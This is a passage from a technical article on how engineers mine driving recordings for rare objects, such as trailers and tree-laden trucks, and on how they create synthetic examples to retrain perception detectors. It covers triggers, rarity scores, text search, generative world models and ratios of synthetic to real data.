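where π is the share of frames with the object, r is the recall and f is the false-alarm rate. Here it is about 0.09%. If a person needs ten seconds to check each frame, finding the nine real ones takes 28 hours.

A second filter can cut this work. It processes only the 10,000 frames the trigger selected, so it can be much slower. SAFe, the anomaly detector that takes 7.7 seconds per image, would need about 21 hours for 10,000 frames and more than two years for ten million. The table assumes the second filter keeps 90% of the real finds.

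| Search of ten million frames | Real finds | False finds | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger alone | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| Second filter keeps 1% of false finds | 8.1 | 100 | 7.5% |
| Second filter keeps 10% of false finds | 8.1 | 1,000 | 0.8% |
| Stricter trigger alone: 50% recall, 0.001% false alarms | 5 | 100 | 4.8% |

With the better second filter, checking takes 18 minutes instead of 28 hours. The 10% row may be more realistic, because the trigger's false finds are the frames that look most like the object, and a second filter with similar features will tend to accept them too. A second filter helps most if it uses different information, such as lidar or a network trained on other images.

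Judging by the last row, a strict trigger is probably better when engineers have plenty of recordings. It finds only half the objects, but they can make up for that by searching more frames. Ten times as many frames would give 50 real finds and 1,000 false ones, which is still only a tenth of the original trigger's false finds.

Strictness matters even more when each car can upload only one image every 30 minutes. Suppose a trigger checks ten images a second and raises one false alarm per thousand images. On average, it would run for 100 seconds before a false alarm blocked it for the next 30 minutes. It would be active for only about 5% of the drive, so the car would miss nearly every real example. With one false alarm per million images, it would be active for 98% of the drive.

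*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo built a public dataset of unusual driving scenes. The company used hand-written rules and large models that process both images and text to search for scenes in categories such as construction, special vehicles and debris. The automated search selected 6,888 miles of driving out of 6,391,012. Human reviewers kept 30% of that selection, or about 0.03% of the total.

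A precision of 30% is far better than the 0.09% in the worked example, but the target was much more common. About one mile in 3,000 qualified, because the categories covered many kinds of unusual scene. The reviewers checked only the scenes the automated search selected, so this figure leaves out any it missed. If the search missed half of the unusual scenes, their true share would be about 0.06%.

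### Disagreement between sensors or models

When two systems disagree about what is in a scene, at least one of them is wrong. Engineers can use these disagreements to find errors without deciding in advance which objects to look for.

The robotaxi company Motional compares the detections its cars make live with those of a more powerful system that processes the recordings afterwards. The offline system can take as long as it needs and can use later frames, in which a distant speck may have become a clearly visible truck. Motional's *Technically Speaking* (2022) explains that the company stores every object the live system missed in a searchable database, along with hundreds of attributes such as speed, lane and distance from the car. An engineer could retrieve, for example, all missed pedestrians within 20 metres. Such searches are useful when a company enters a new city. After Motional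 expanded to Santa Monica, for example, its cars encountered many more people carrying surfboards.

Disagreement between detectors is too common to be a good sign of rarity by itself. In the comparison by Cao and colleagues, the camera and lidar detectors disagreed on 27% of the trucks. Both missed another 26%, and a search for disagreement would not find those trucks.

Engineers can also search for bad driving instead of bad detections. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the Critic, a separate AI system that checks the millions of miles its cars drive each week for problems such as traffic violations and uncomfortable braking. The company says that without the Critic, the driving software would risk evaluating its own performance. But a missed trailer in a lane the car never enters may not affect its driving, so this kind of search could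 easily overlook the error.

### Separating rare objects from hard ones

In active learning, engineers use the current network to choose which unlabelled examples people should label next. They usually pick the examples the network is least certain about. After retraining the network with the new labels, they use it to choose another batch.

One way to measure uncertainty is by how much the detectors in an ensemble disagree about an object, for example by the variance of their confidence scores. However, detectors disagree both about objects that are rare in the training data and about objects that are hard to make out. More examples can help with an oddly shaped truck, but they do little for an ordinary car so far away or so well hidden that the sensors barely register it. *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (Jiang, Najibi and colleagues at Waymo,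 2022) tested how much this distinction matters.

The researchers trained a lidar detector on a random 10% of the Waymo Open Dataset's training recordings and treated the other 90% as unlabelled. They divided the unlabelled recordings into tracks, each following one object through a recording. Each method could select 1,268 tracks, about 3% of the total, for people to label. Software labelled the rest, and the researchers retrained the detector on all the labelled data. They used vehicles longer than seven metres as a proxy for rare objects.

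The simplest improvement was a filter for hard objects. The researchers took the objects with the highest ensemble variance and kept only those within 50 metres that had more than 200 lidar points.

Their other method measures rarity directly. The detector represents each object as a list of numbers, x. The researchers trained a model called a normalizing flow to convert these lists into new ones, z, that follow a bell curve. The conversion is reversible, so the model can calculate how common the original list is:

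log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(dz/dx)|

The last term corrects for how much the conversion stretches or compresses the space around x. The rarity score is −log p(x), which is high for objects unlike most others.

The table gives the share of large vehicles among the chosen tracks and the retrained detector's average precision out of 100.

| How tracks were chosen | Large vehicles chosen | All vehicles | Large vehicles |
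|---|---|---|---|
| No extra data | – | 84.5 | 37.8 |
| At random | 2.6% | 87.3 | 35.5 |
| Ensemble variance | 13.7% | 86.9 | 35.3 |
| Ensemble variance, hard objects removed | 24.6% | 88.6 | 47.8 |
| Rarity | 30.6% | 88.2 | 48.3 |
| Rarity, hard objects removed, better automatic labels | 31.9% | 90.4 | 57.1 |
| Everything labelled by people | – | 89.5 | 60.2 |

Selecting data by ensemble variance yielded about five times as many large vehicles as random selection, but the detector became no better at finding them, probably because many were too distant or too well hidden for it to learn much from. Even a method that used the correct labels to find the detector's errors reached only 34.1 on large vehicles. Detection of large vehicles improved when hard objects were removed.

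Mining accounts for only part of the best result, because a stronger offline system also labelled the remaining tracks. With that system and no mining, the detector scored 41.9 on large vehicles, and adding mining raised the score to 57.1. When the team doubled the number of tracks that people labelled, the score reached 61.2, slightly above that of the detector trained entirely on human labels.

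The 50-metre limit would exclude a trailer 90 metres away, where detection matters most at highway speed. But annotators labelled whole tracks, so choosing a trailer at 40 metres would also include the frames in which it was farther away.

If engineers already know what kind of object they want, a simple rule may work just as well. Choosing the vehicles with the largest predicted boxes gave 49.8 on large vehicles, slightly better than rarity alone, but only 86.5 on all vehicles. But a rarity score can also find objects nobody specified. The rarest examples in the Waymo data included flatbed trailers, truck loading ramps and a motorcycle underneath a trailer. Some were labeling errors, so a rarity search can also help engineers clean up a dataset.

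Engineers can calculate a cruder rarity score from lists of the objects in each image. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) uses

r(e) = log((N + α) / (nₑ + α))

N can be read as the number of images, nₑ as the number that contain element e, and α as a small constant. If α is 1 and sofas appear in 100 of a million images while cars appear in 900,000, each sofa scores 9.2 and each car scores 0.1. Adding up the scores would rank an image with 100 cars (10.5) above one with a sofa and two cars (9.4), so the method adjusts for the number of objects in the image. It cannot count an object missing from the list, so it depends on the software or person that wrote the list.

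### Searching by text or sample image

Vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, make it possible to search for an object by typing its name. The model converts every stored image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and does the same with the query. Software then ranks the images by cosine similarity,

similarity = (q · x) / (|q| |x|)

where q is the query's embedding and x is the image's. A score of 1 means that the two lists point in the same direction. Engineers can compute the image embeddings once and reuse them for every search. They can also use a sample picture as the query, for instance a frame from the original failure.

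Measuring how well a search works requires knowing every image that contains the object, including any the search missed. For *SearchAD*, Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues (2026) combined 423,798 frames from eleven driving datasets and had people inspect all of them for 90 rare classes, such as wheelchairs, deer and active emergency lights. The work took eight months and, at more than a minute per image, must have required over 7,000 hours. Thirty of the classes appear in fewer than 250 of the 344,966 training and validation images.

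The team tested eight models without extra training. Text queries used keywords and descriptions, and image queries used five sample pictures of each class. The scores below are average precision, averaged over the classes in each group. A search that ranked every relevant image above the rest would score 100.

| Model and query | All 90 classes | People | Objects | Signs | Trailers | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
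| NARADIO, text | 14.3 | 9.7 | 14.1 | 4.1 | 16.0 | 17.2 |
| NARADIO, sample images | 8.3 | 3.8 | 7.6 | 1.8 | 13.6 | 14.3 |
| OpenCLIP, text | 7.5 | 7.4 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 3.8 | 7.7 |
| OpenCLIP, sample images | 4.0 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 0.7 | 3.0 | 3.8 |

NARADIO was the best model for both kinds of query. Text probably works better because a phrase names only the object, whereas a photograph of someone on crutches also contains a street, parked cars and weather, with nothing to indicate which of these the engineer wants. The gap between text and image queries was small for trailers, a group that includes caravans and boat trailers but not the large truck trailers in the Florida crashes.

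Another measure is R-precision. For a class that appears in 100 images, it is the percentage of the first 100 results that show that class. NARADIO averaged 17.9% with text, so an engineer would find about 18 relevant images in those 100 results. Random selection from the roughly 79,000 test images would find about one relevant image in every 800. The search is therefore very useful for finding some examples, but poor at finding all of them.

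NARADIO's main advantage is that it compares the query with 4,096 separate patches of each image. OpenCLIP condenses the whole image into one list of numbers, so information about a small object can easily be lost. But at two bytes per number, NARADIO's embeddings for ten million images would take up about 94 terabytes, compared with 20 gigabytes for OpenCLIP's.

The model sometimes confused things with related meanings. A search for medical staff returned ambulances, and a search for open hoods returned cars with open trunks and doors. The model also mistook dirty windshields for fog. Training another model, BLIP2, on examples from the dataset raised its score with text queries from 9.1 to 12.1, so part of the problem is that general models have learned too little about rare road objects.

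Single images are not enough to find events such as a truck turning across the car's path. RefAV, a method described in *SMc2f* (2026), converts a typed request into a short computer program built from ready-made functions. In principle, such a program could search for any truck that crosses ahead of the car at roughly a right angle, regardless of the truck's colour or the lighting. The benchmark for this kind of search has 1,000 driving logs, each 15 seconds long.

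### Testing mined examples on nuScenes

Finding rare objects is useful only if training on them improves the network. Tsujimoto tested for this improvement on nuScenes by using a vision-language model to choose training data for the lidar detector CenterPoint.

An ordinary camera detector cut out the objects in more than 40,000 images, and CLIP converted each cutout into an embedding. Two statistical methods then selected about 10,000 unusual cutouts. One picked out embeddings far from their nearest neighbours on a two-dimensional map, and the other picked out embeddings that a few random splits of the data could isolate. Qwen2-VL, a small vision-language model, wrote a caption for each selected cutout, and software matched the captions to a list of concepts. This identified about 1,000 bicycles and motorcycles, which were the target classes, and 6,000 other rare objects. The software treated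 the rest as common.

Tsujimoto trained three versions of the detector, each on 20% of the data. The first used only random scenes. The second used half random scenes and half scenes chosen for rare objects in general. The third also used half random scenes, but the rest were chosen for the two target classes.

| Training data | All classes | Car | Trailer | Motorcycle | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
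| 20% random | 43.3 | 81.1 | 28.2 | 31.1 | 7.5 |
| 10% random, 10% rare objects | 44.0 | 81.4 | 30.5 | 31.2 | 7.8 |
| 10% random, 10% target classes | 44.7 | 81.2 | 31.2 | 34.6 | 11.2 |
| 100% | 56.3 | 84.9 | 31.8 | 55.3 | 37.4 |

Searching for bicycles and motorcycles raised their scores by 3.7 and 3.5 points. The general search for rare objects barely changed either score, so searching by name worked better when the missing class was known. But trailers also gained 3.0 points, even though the scenes were chosen for bicycles and motorcycles. Either those scenes happened to contain useful trailers, or differences of about three points can arise by chance.

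The paper emphasises that the targeted version reached about 80% of the full dataset's score with a fifth of the data. Randomly chosen scenes reached 77%, so mining added only about three percentage points. The full dataset's bicycle score was also more than three times the targeted version's. Tsujimoto left a direct comparison with active learning to later work, so the results don't show whether the captions were worth the extra computation.

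### Automating the search at Mobileye

After Karpathy's 2021 talk, someone asked him whether software could create the triggers automatically. He doubted it, saying that a general trigger would not match the network's actual errors and that a person had to "intuit" that something like a tunnel would be difficult.

In *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026), Mobileye, which supplied the vision chip in the Williston car, describes a system called Meteor that is meant to do this work. Mobileye says Meteor uses several AI agents to search millions of hours of recordings. Meteor identifies a failure, proposes a cause, and writes text queries to find similar scenes. If the network fails in those scenes too, Meteor selects examples for training.

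In the company's example, the network had missed hazards on the road. Meteor generated the hypothesis that the network gave low confidence to small, low objects that blended into the road or had unusual shapes, and then searched for more such objects. Mobileye says it aims to find recurring failures, such as those involving partly hidden pedestrians, rather than "black swan" events that are unlikely to happen twice.

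This is the company's own account, and it doesn't include figures for how often the proposed causes were right or how much the training examples helped. Finding more failures in similar scenes doesn't prove the proposed cause. If the network misses 20% of small objects that blend into the road and 19% of small objects that stand out, the problem is size rather than contrast. A sound test would have to search for both groups.

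### What a search can miss

A search that relies on the network's own output can miss the same objects the network misses. The Tesla at Williston kept no picture of the trailer because its software never reacted to it. A trigger based on uncertainty also misses errors that the network makes with high confidence.

The US version of Tesla's trigger patent was granted in November 2026. Its first claim, as quoted in Nebula's *Tesla patents system to pick which car sensor data helps train its AI*, is limited to a classifier that runs after the main network's intermediate result indicates that the network "cannot make a predetermined classification". If the network confidently labelled a trailer as sky, that condition might never be met. The rarity method of Jiang and colleagues has a related gap. It takes features only from inside the detector's boxes, so an object without a box gets no rarity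 score.

A classifier on an intermediate layer may find some objects that the final output misses, because the later layers can discard useful information. It is safer still to use signals that don't come from the network, such as a driver braking hard for something the software did not report, or a lidar return from an apparently empty road.

Checking random frames is an impractical way to measure how much a search misses. If an object appears in one frame per million, people would have to check three million frames for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. Hiding known examples among the recordings and counting how many the search finds takes less work. If it finds 30 of 40 hidden trailers, its recall is about 75% for trailers like those. Embacher and colleagues point out that datasets that software has already filtered, such as CODA, are unsuitable for this test. The filter may have removed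 the most difficult examples, and it makes rare objects look more common than they are.

**Near-duplicate frames.** A car that records ten images a second and takes five seconds to pass an overturned truck will record 50 images of the same truck. In the base-rate example, all ten real frames could come from one second of video. The trigger might find nearly all of them or none, and finding nine would add only one truck to the training set. Engineers should therefore count separate objects and places, not frames. Limiting each car to one upload every 30 minutes prevents repeats from that car, but a hundred cars passing the same truck could still each upload an image of it.

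Duplicates can also make a repair look better than it is. If pictures of one truck are in both the training set and the test set, the network can pass the test by memorising that truck. To prevent this, engineers should put all recordings of an event into the same set.

Text queries and object triggers find only what someone thought to search for. In his 2019 talk, Karpathy showed a truck carrying a truck that was carrying a third truck, and said he had not known such a thing existed. Searches based on rarity or disagreement can turn up objects like this, but they also return many oddities that don't matter for driving. It makes sense for reviewers to spend most of their time on the known failure and some on the strangest objects in the recordings.

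No search can find an object that the cars never recorded. If an object appears once in every 100 million frames, a collection of 10 million frames has about a 90% chance of containing no example of it.

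## Staging and generating examples that recordings do not supply

If an object appears once in 100 million frames, a car that records ten frames a second must drive about 280,000 hours to collect 100 frames of it. Engineers who can't wait that long have to make the examples themselves.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Driving The Long Tail*, argue that collecting more ordinary driving is far too slow for the rarest cases. A network's average error tends to fall in proportion to n^(−α), where n is the number of training examples and α is usually below 0.1. If the i-th most common scenario occurs with a frequency proportional to i^(−β), they derive

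α = (β − 1) / 2β

which gives 0.1 for β = 1.25. Cutting the error from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁶ would then take 10⁴⁰ times as much data. Nobody has measured such a curve over anything like that range, and both men are executives at Mobileye, which builds tools for targeted training. Still, even a much steeper curve would make random collection a poor way to fix one rare failure.

There are four main ways to make the missing examples.

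| Source | Cost | Realism | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged scene on a closed site | High for every scene | Real light and sensor data, but few objects and places | Drawn by annotators or computed from measured positions |
| Object pasted into a real image | Very low | Real background, often with wrong light or missing shadows | Exact, from the outline of the pasted object |
| Rendered simulation | High to build, then low per image | Artificial surfaces and light | Computed by the graphics engine |
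| Video from a generative model | Moderate, mostly computing | Convincing, but the rare object may look wrong | Correct only if the model draws the requested object in the requested place |

### Staged scenes

To recreate a scene in which the system missed a trailer, engineers park a hired truck across a closed road and drive towards it with the same cameras, radar and lidar that their cars carry. Waymo did something similar with school buses in Austin. The recordings include effects that are hard to imitate, such as a white trailer wall that saturates the camera. Annotators can draw boxes around the trailer, or software can project the trailer's location, recorded by a positioning receiver on it, into each image.

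Staged recordings lack variety. Eight hours of recording at ten frames a second gives 288,000 images, but they may all show one trailer at one site. A network trained on them could learn to recognise the empty test track instead of the trailer. Engineers can reduce this risk by also recording ordinary trucks at the same site, and the site with no truck. Adding variety takes a lot of work, since recording only three trailers from eight angles at four times of day requires 96 set-ups. At least one trailer and one location should stay out of the training set for use in testing.

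Some scenes are too dangerous to stage with real people. Dummies and foam vehicles can replace them, but these look artificial too.

### Pasting objects into photographs

Copy-paste augmentation cuts an object out of one image and puts it into another. Each pixel of the new image is

J = M × O + (1 − M) × B

where O is the object's image, B is the background photograph and M is a mask, equal to 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. Values between 0 and 1 soften the border. The smallest rectangle around the mask is the new label. If the object covers a car that was already in the photograph, the software must also shrink or delete that car's box.

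An object's size in the image must match its position. For the simple camera used earlier, a 53-foot trailer that is 404 pixels wide must have its lower edge about five pixels below the horizon. Moving it down until it seems to rest on the road would remove the gap underneath, which may be part of what made the trailer unlike the network's training examples.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structured-Prior-Guided Diffusion Inpainting with Physical Consistency for Traffic Sign Augmentation* that pasting also can't create new objects, only copy existing ones. Newer methods therefore use a generative model to paint a different object each time. *LTDA-Drive* (2025) erases a common object from a street scene and paints a rare one in its place, sampling its box size from real objects of that class. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Multi-Object Insertion for Detection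 Data Augmentation*, plan all the boxes before filling them in. On drone images, the inserted objects raised average precision from 22.9 to 31.0 for buses and from 7.2 to 12.2 for trucks.

It is less clear how realistic the examples have to be. *Scene-Aware Location Modeling for Data Augmentation in Automotive Object Detection* (2025) suggests that for extremely rare classes, a wide variety of objects may help more than realistic placement.

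Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks*, compared crude and realistic ways of inserting objects. They built 3D models of ten kinds of object and placed each in seven nuScenes scenes. They took six frames from each of the 70 videos and added these 420 samples to 28,130 real ones. In one version, they simply projected the object onto the images. In the other, a video model redrew the scene with suitable shadows and reflections. The table gives the detector's average precision over all classes.

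| Training length | Real data only | With plain insertion | With redrawn insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36.1 | 40.1 | 40.7 |
| Double | 42.2 | 42.9 | 43.6 |
| Triple | 43.1 | 43.1 | 44.5 |

Plain insertion achieved most of the gain with standard training but added nothing when training ran three times as long, while the redrawn scenes still added 1.4 points. Part of the large gain under standard training therefore seems to come from faster learning, which longer training on real data can match. After the longer training, the redrawn scenes raised the trailer score from 15.4 to 19.0 but lowered the bicycle score from 45.4 to 43.9.

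Making the 420 samples took under three hours of computing and about five minutes of human work. Objects inserted far away helped slightly more than close ones, probably because a close object hides others that the detector could have learned from.

### Rendered simulation

A graphics engine computes an image from three-dimensional models, light sources and a virtual camera. Because the engine also records which model produced each pixel, it can supply labels and distances without annotators.

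*Object Detection for Autonomous Driving in Chinese Rural Scenes* (Zhu, Lin and Wu, 2026) used Unreal Engine, a video-game engine, to build country roads with electric tricycles and market stalls. For every image, the engine produced a second one in which each class of object had its own colour. A script then drew a box around each connected patch of colour. This method can still produce wrong labels, because two tricycles that touch in the image form a single patch and may get a single box.

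In a simulator, each new kind of object needs a 3D model, and someone has to arrange the scene around it. A simulator can also reconstruct a scene from real recordings, which makes the images more realistic. *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (2025), from the chip company Nvidia, notes that these reconstructions degrade when the virtual camera moves far from the recorded route, and that their lighting and weather are hard to change.

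### Video from generative world models

A generative world model produces video of a scene in response to instructions such as a map, the car's path and a box for each object. Many of these models learn by removing noise. During training, software mixes a real video x₀ with random noise ε,

xₜ = (1 − t)ε + t x₀

and the network learns to predict x₀ − ε, the direction from the noise to the video. To make a new video, the software starts with pure noise and follows the predicted direction in steps. The boxes given as instructions then serve as labels.

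*Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* uses this approach to change a recorded scene's weather or time of day while keeping its layout. A language model rewrites the scene's description, for instance from a clear night to a snowy one, and the generator produces a new video that reuses the original boxes.

Waymo (2026) built its world model on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind trained on a very large collection of videos. Further training enabled it to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can control the output by altering the car's path, rearranging the road and traffic, or typing a description. Waymo's demonstrations include an elephant, a tornado and a broken-down truck facing the wrong way. The model can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into the images and lidar data that a Waymo car might have recorded in the same scene.

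These are demonstrations, and Waymo gives no figures for how closely the generated lidar matches real lidar or whether its cars detect rare objects better as a result. It presents the model mainly as a way to test its driving software, but an unrealistic elephant could make test results misleading as easily as it could harm training.

Mobileye has a generator called Genario, which starts from a failure that its Meteor system has diagnosed. Genario recreates the failure as a synthetic scene, then varies the obstacle's shape, size and position, the road and the weather. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua express the goal as

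min_θ max_s E[loss on G(s)]

where θ stands for the network's weights, s is a scenario that can be named, such as a fallen motorcyclist facing traffic, and G(s) is a set of variations on it. Software looks for the scenario with the highest average error, and training then reduces that error. Averaging over many variations prevents one mislabelled clip from dominating. Mobileye fills G(s) with real recordings where it can and generates more when they run out.

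Meteor accepts a diagnosis if the network's error on G(s) is well above normal. If many of the variations in G(s) are synthetic, poorly drawn images could raise the error and lead Meteor to accept a weakness that doesn't exist on real roads. Mobileye shows examples of Genario's scenes but gives no detection results from before and after training on them.

### A truck loaded with trees

*M4World* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) does report such results. The team, mostly from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, wanted a detector to find trucks carrying large trees. From behind, the branches hide almost the whole truck. Hundreds of thousands of hours of driving data contained fewer than five clips of such trucks.

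The team trained a world model on about 40,000 ordinary clips, but found that general driving data did not guarantee reliable control over rare objects. It then adapted the model with the few real clips of tree trucks, drawing half of the training samples from them and half from ordinary driving. To preserve what the model had already learned, the team froze its weights and trained a small correction, a method called LoRA. A weight matrix W becomes

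W + BA

where B and A are two much thinner matrices. For example, if W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and B and A are eight numbers wide on their thin sides, training adjusts 16,000 numbers instead of a million. The adaptation took only a few hundred training steps.

The team used the adapted model to generate 500 ten-second clips of tree trucks and added them to 50,000 real clips.

| Training data for the detector | Recall on tree trucks | Average precision on the regular test set |
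|---|---|---|
| 50,000 real clips | 1.0% | 66.7% |
| 50,000 real and 500 synthetic clips | 69.7% | 66.8% |

The test set had 99 boxes around tree trucks. The detector went from finding one of them to finding 69, while its performance on ordinary objects stayed the same. Synthetic clips made up only 1% of the training data.

But the 99 boxes may show very few trucks, since one truck filmed for ten seconds at ten frames a second could supply them all. Cheng and colleagues don't say how many trucks the boxes show, or whether they also used any of the test footage to adapt the generator. If they did, the detector may have learned the appearance of those particular trucks. They also don't report precision for tree trucks, but the steady score on the regular test set makes many false detections unlikely.

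The experiment did not compare generation with simpler remedies, such as repeating the few real clips many times or pasting tree trucks into other scenes. These would have needed less computing, though generation did not need an especially large amount. At the speed reported for the model's fast version, 500 clips from six cameras and a lidar would take about six hours on eight A100 graphics processors.

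### Artefacts and badly drawn objects

Zeng and colleagues measured the gap between real and synthetic images by regenerating the whole nuScenes validation set using the same bounding boxes. A detector that scored 36.1 on the real images scored 24.4 on the generated ones. Some of the drop comes from unrealistic appearance and some from objects drawn slightly out of place.

The gap can also give a network a misleading clue. If every synthetic clip in a training set shows a tree truck and no real clip does, any trace the generator leaves, such as unusually smooth asphalt, predicts the truck perfectly. The network can reduce its training error by learning the trace, which real roads don't have. The same kind of clue apparently inflated one method's early score on the Fishyscapes benchmark.

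To break the link between the trace and the rare object, engineers can also generate scenes without the object. They can paste in ordinary cars the same way they paste in unusual ones. They should also measure recall separately on real and synthetic examples. A detector that finds 95% of generated trucks but only 40% of real ones has probably learned to rely on traces of the generator.

Automatic filters remove only the more obvious faults in generated clips. In *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams*, a vision-language model rejects clips in which objects vanish or change shape, about 3% of the total, but it would miss a faint, consistent artifact.

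Generators also have rare cases that their training data barely covers. If the training data is ordinary driving, it includes thousands of normal trucks, so a generator prompted for a strange truck may produce something closer to normal. For a trailer that the detector missed, it might lower the side or fill in the space underneath. The picture could look realistic and still lack the feature that the detector needed to learn.

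Traffic signs make such errors easy to count. Li, Gao and colleagues found that FLUX.1 Fill, a large general image model, reproduced a sign's text exactly only 44.2% of the time. A detector trained on a sign that is labelled "speed limit 100" but shows "10" learns a wrong answer, which the team considers worse than having no image. Their smaller model, which receives a template of the correct sign, got the text right 91.1% of the time. Adding its images raised average precision on rare signs by a factor of 1.23 to 7.40, with the largest gain when only 10% of the real data was available. Templates exist for signs because official standards specify exactly how they look, but there are none for a mattress or a load of trees.

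The generator may also omit a requested object or draw extra ones. An extra truck has no box, so it does the same harm as a real truck that annotators missed. In *M4World*, a vision-language model judged that 90.6% of the generated objects it checked belonged to the requested class, compared with 95.4% in real video. On driving images, Huang and colleagues' method had an average error of 1.9 in the number of inserted objects, compared with 5.5 for the best competing method.

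### How much synthetic data to add

Many reported gains from synthetic data come from unequal comparisons. Zeng and colleagues point out that earlier researchers often trained a detector on synthetic images and then on real ones, which doubled the training time. When Zeng's team trained a detector on real data alone for just as long, it scored 38.4, higher than detectors that also used data from four earlier generators (35.4 to 38.1).

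Other experiments vary the ratio of synthetic to real data directly. Zhu, Lin and Wu varied it for 13 detectors on rural roads, *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* for detecting vehicles and predicting a car's path, and *SoccerSynth-Detection* (2025) for detecting football players. *The Effects of Synthetic Data and Label Distribution on Canola Branch Counting* (2026) tested 30 ratios for counting branches.

| Task | Synthetic items per real item | Result |
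|---|---|---|
| Rural road objects | 0.5 and 1 | 5 of 13 detectors improved at 0.5, and 12 of 13 were worse than with real data alone at 1 |
| Vehicles, Waymo data | 0.5 and 1 | Best at 0.5 |
| Vehicles, 20,000 Nvidia clips | 0.5 and 1 | Still improving at 1 |
| Predicting the car's path | 0.5 to 3 | Most of the gain came by 1, with slight gains up to 3 |
| Football players | 0.5 to about 1.5 | Best ratio depended on the detector and dataset |
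| Plant branches | Up to 30 settings | Best at 7, and worse than real data alone above about 22 |

Most of the detectors that Zhu, Lin and Wu tested did not improve at a ratio of 0.5, which they call the best. RT-DETR-L, the only transformer-based detector, fell from 0.736 to 0.692. They also trained the real-only versions on a laptop and the mixed versions on a server, with different batch sizes, so small differences may not be due to the data.

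The results vary partly because adding synthetic images does two things at once. It increases variety, but it also reduces the influence of the real images. At seven synthetic images per real one, real images supply only an eighth of the training error. *Understanding Trade offs When Conditioning Synthetic Data* (2025) separates these effects with the formula

L = αL_real + (1 − α)L_synthetic

where α is the weight of the real data, whatever the number of images. With α fixed at 0.5, performance kept improving as the synthetic set grew. Some of the limits in the table may therefore come from neglecting real images, which engineers can correct without discarding synthetic ones.

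*Data-Centric Visual Development for Self-Driving Labs* (2025), a study of bubble detection in automated laboratories, replaced varying shares of the real training images with synthetic ones while keeping the total at 2,240. Accuracy hardly changed when up to 25% of the images were synthetic and was still at least 99.17% at 75%, but it was markedly lower when all of them were synthetic.

The test images need to be real, too. *How Real is CARLAs Dynamic Vision Sensor?* (2025) studied a camera that records changes in brightness. Balanced mixtures of real and synthetic training data seemed best on a validation set that was 47% synthetic, but on purely real test data, performance rose roughly in line with the share of real training data.

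The content of synthetic images can matter more than their number. In the plant study, the best ratio reduced the counting error from 1.069 to 0.988. Making the distribution of branch counts in the synthetic plants resemble that of real plants reduced the error to 0.927, and smoothing the distribution reduced it to 0.912. *Closed Loop Dynamic Driving Data Mixture for Real-Synthetic Co-Training* (Ruan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) grouped driving scenes by type and added synthetic ones where the driving software performed worst. This gave better results than indiscriminate mixing and used fewer synthetic scenes.

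Targeted additions can be very small. In *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams*, adding 2% synthetic clips of sharp left turns, pedestrians and other vulnerable road users reduced the path error in scenes with such road users from 0.774 to 0.692, while the overall error barely changed, from 0.920 to 0.923. Zeng and colleagues added 1.5%. When they inserted 35 scenes instead of seven, their detector's score fell from 44.5 to 43.6 after triple the training. For a single known failure, 1% or 2% is a sensible starting point, and engineers can add more as long as recall on real, held-out examples keeps rising.

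## Labelling and retraining without damaging other abilities

New frames of a rare object help a network only if their labels agree with those on the older training images. A search may return 1,000 good frames of truck trailers seen from the side, but if thousands of older frames show the same view and leave the trailer unlabelled, the retrained network may still miss it. Retraining can also make the network detect trailers that aren't there or miss cars it used to find.

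### Choosing a class for the object

Annotators first need to know what to call the object. They can add it to an existing class, create a new one, or use a general class such as "other obstacle".

An existing class is the simplest choice if the car should respond to the object as it does to the rest of the class. For example, the label "truck" is enough to make the car stop for an overturned truck. Annotators can add a tag such as "overturned" so that engineers can measure recall on these trucks separately. The tag also lets engineers create a separate class later without redrawing the boxes.

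Adding a new class makes sense if the car has to respond differently to the objects in it, as it does to a school bus with flashing lights, but the extra class can lower recall. Suppose a detector gives a strange vehicle a 90% probability of "truck". If engineers split that class into trucks and trailers, the detector may give each 45%, and at a threshold of 50% it reports neither. The braking software can avoid this by adding the probabilities of related classes before it applies the threshold.

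The label "other obstacle" suits a mattress or a fallen branch, because the car only needs to detect that something solid is in the way. The labelling instructions should set a minimum size and exclude harmless things, because including plastic bags trains the car to brake for them. The class also covers objects with little in common, so examples of mattresses may not help the detector find ladders.

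Clear questions reduce disagreement between annotators. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, rechecked the pedestrians in the KITTI driving dataset, with 11 people answering each question. When they asked whether an object was a pedestrian, the 95% confidence interval for the share of "yes" answers was 0.41 wide on average. Splitting this into two questions, whether the object was a real human and what the person was doing, narrowed the interval to 0.29, partly because it collected twice as many answers. It also increased the work per box from 38 to 57 seconds.

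### Old frames where the object has no label

An unlabelled trailer counts as background in training, which weakens the effect of the labelled ones. Suppose the training set contains a labelled side-on trailers and m unlabelled ones that look the same. The probability of "trailer" that gives the lowest average training error is

p = a / (a + m)

With 1,000 labelled and 2,000 unlabelled trailers, p is 33%. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector would report no trailers, however long training continued. If annotators labelled 1,900 of the unlabelled trailers, p would rise to 97%. Leaving those 1,900 regions out of training instead would raise p to 91%, without anyone drawing exact boxes.

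The effect is less exact in practice because real networks can memorise individual frames. But *Sampling Techniques for Large-Scale Object Detection from Sparsely Annotated Objects* (2018) deleted labels from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and found that the harm grew with the share of labels removed.

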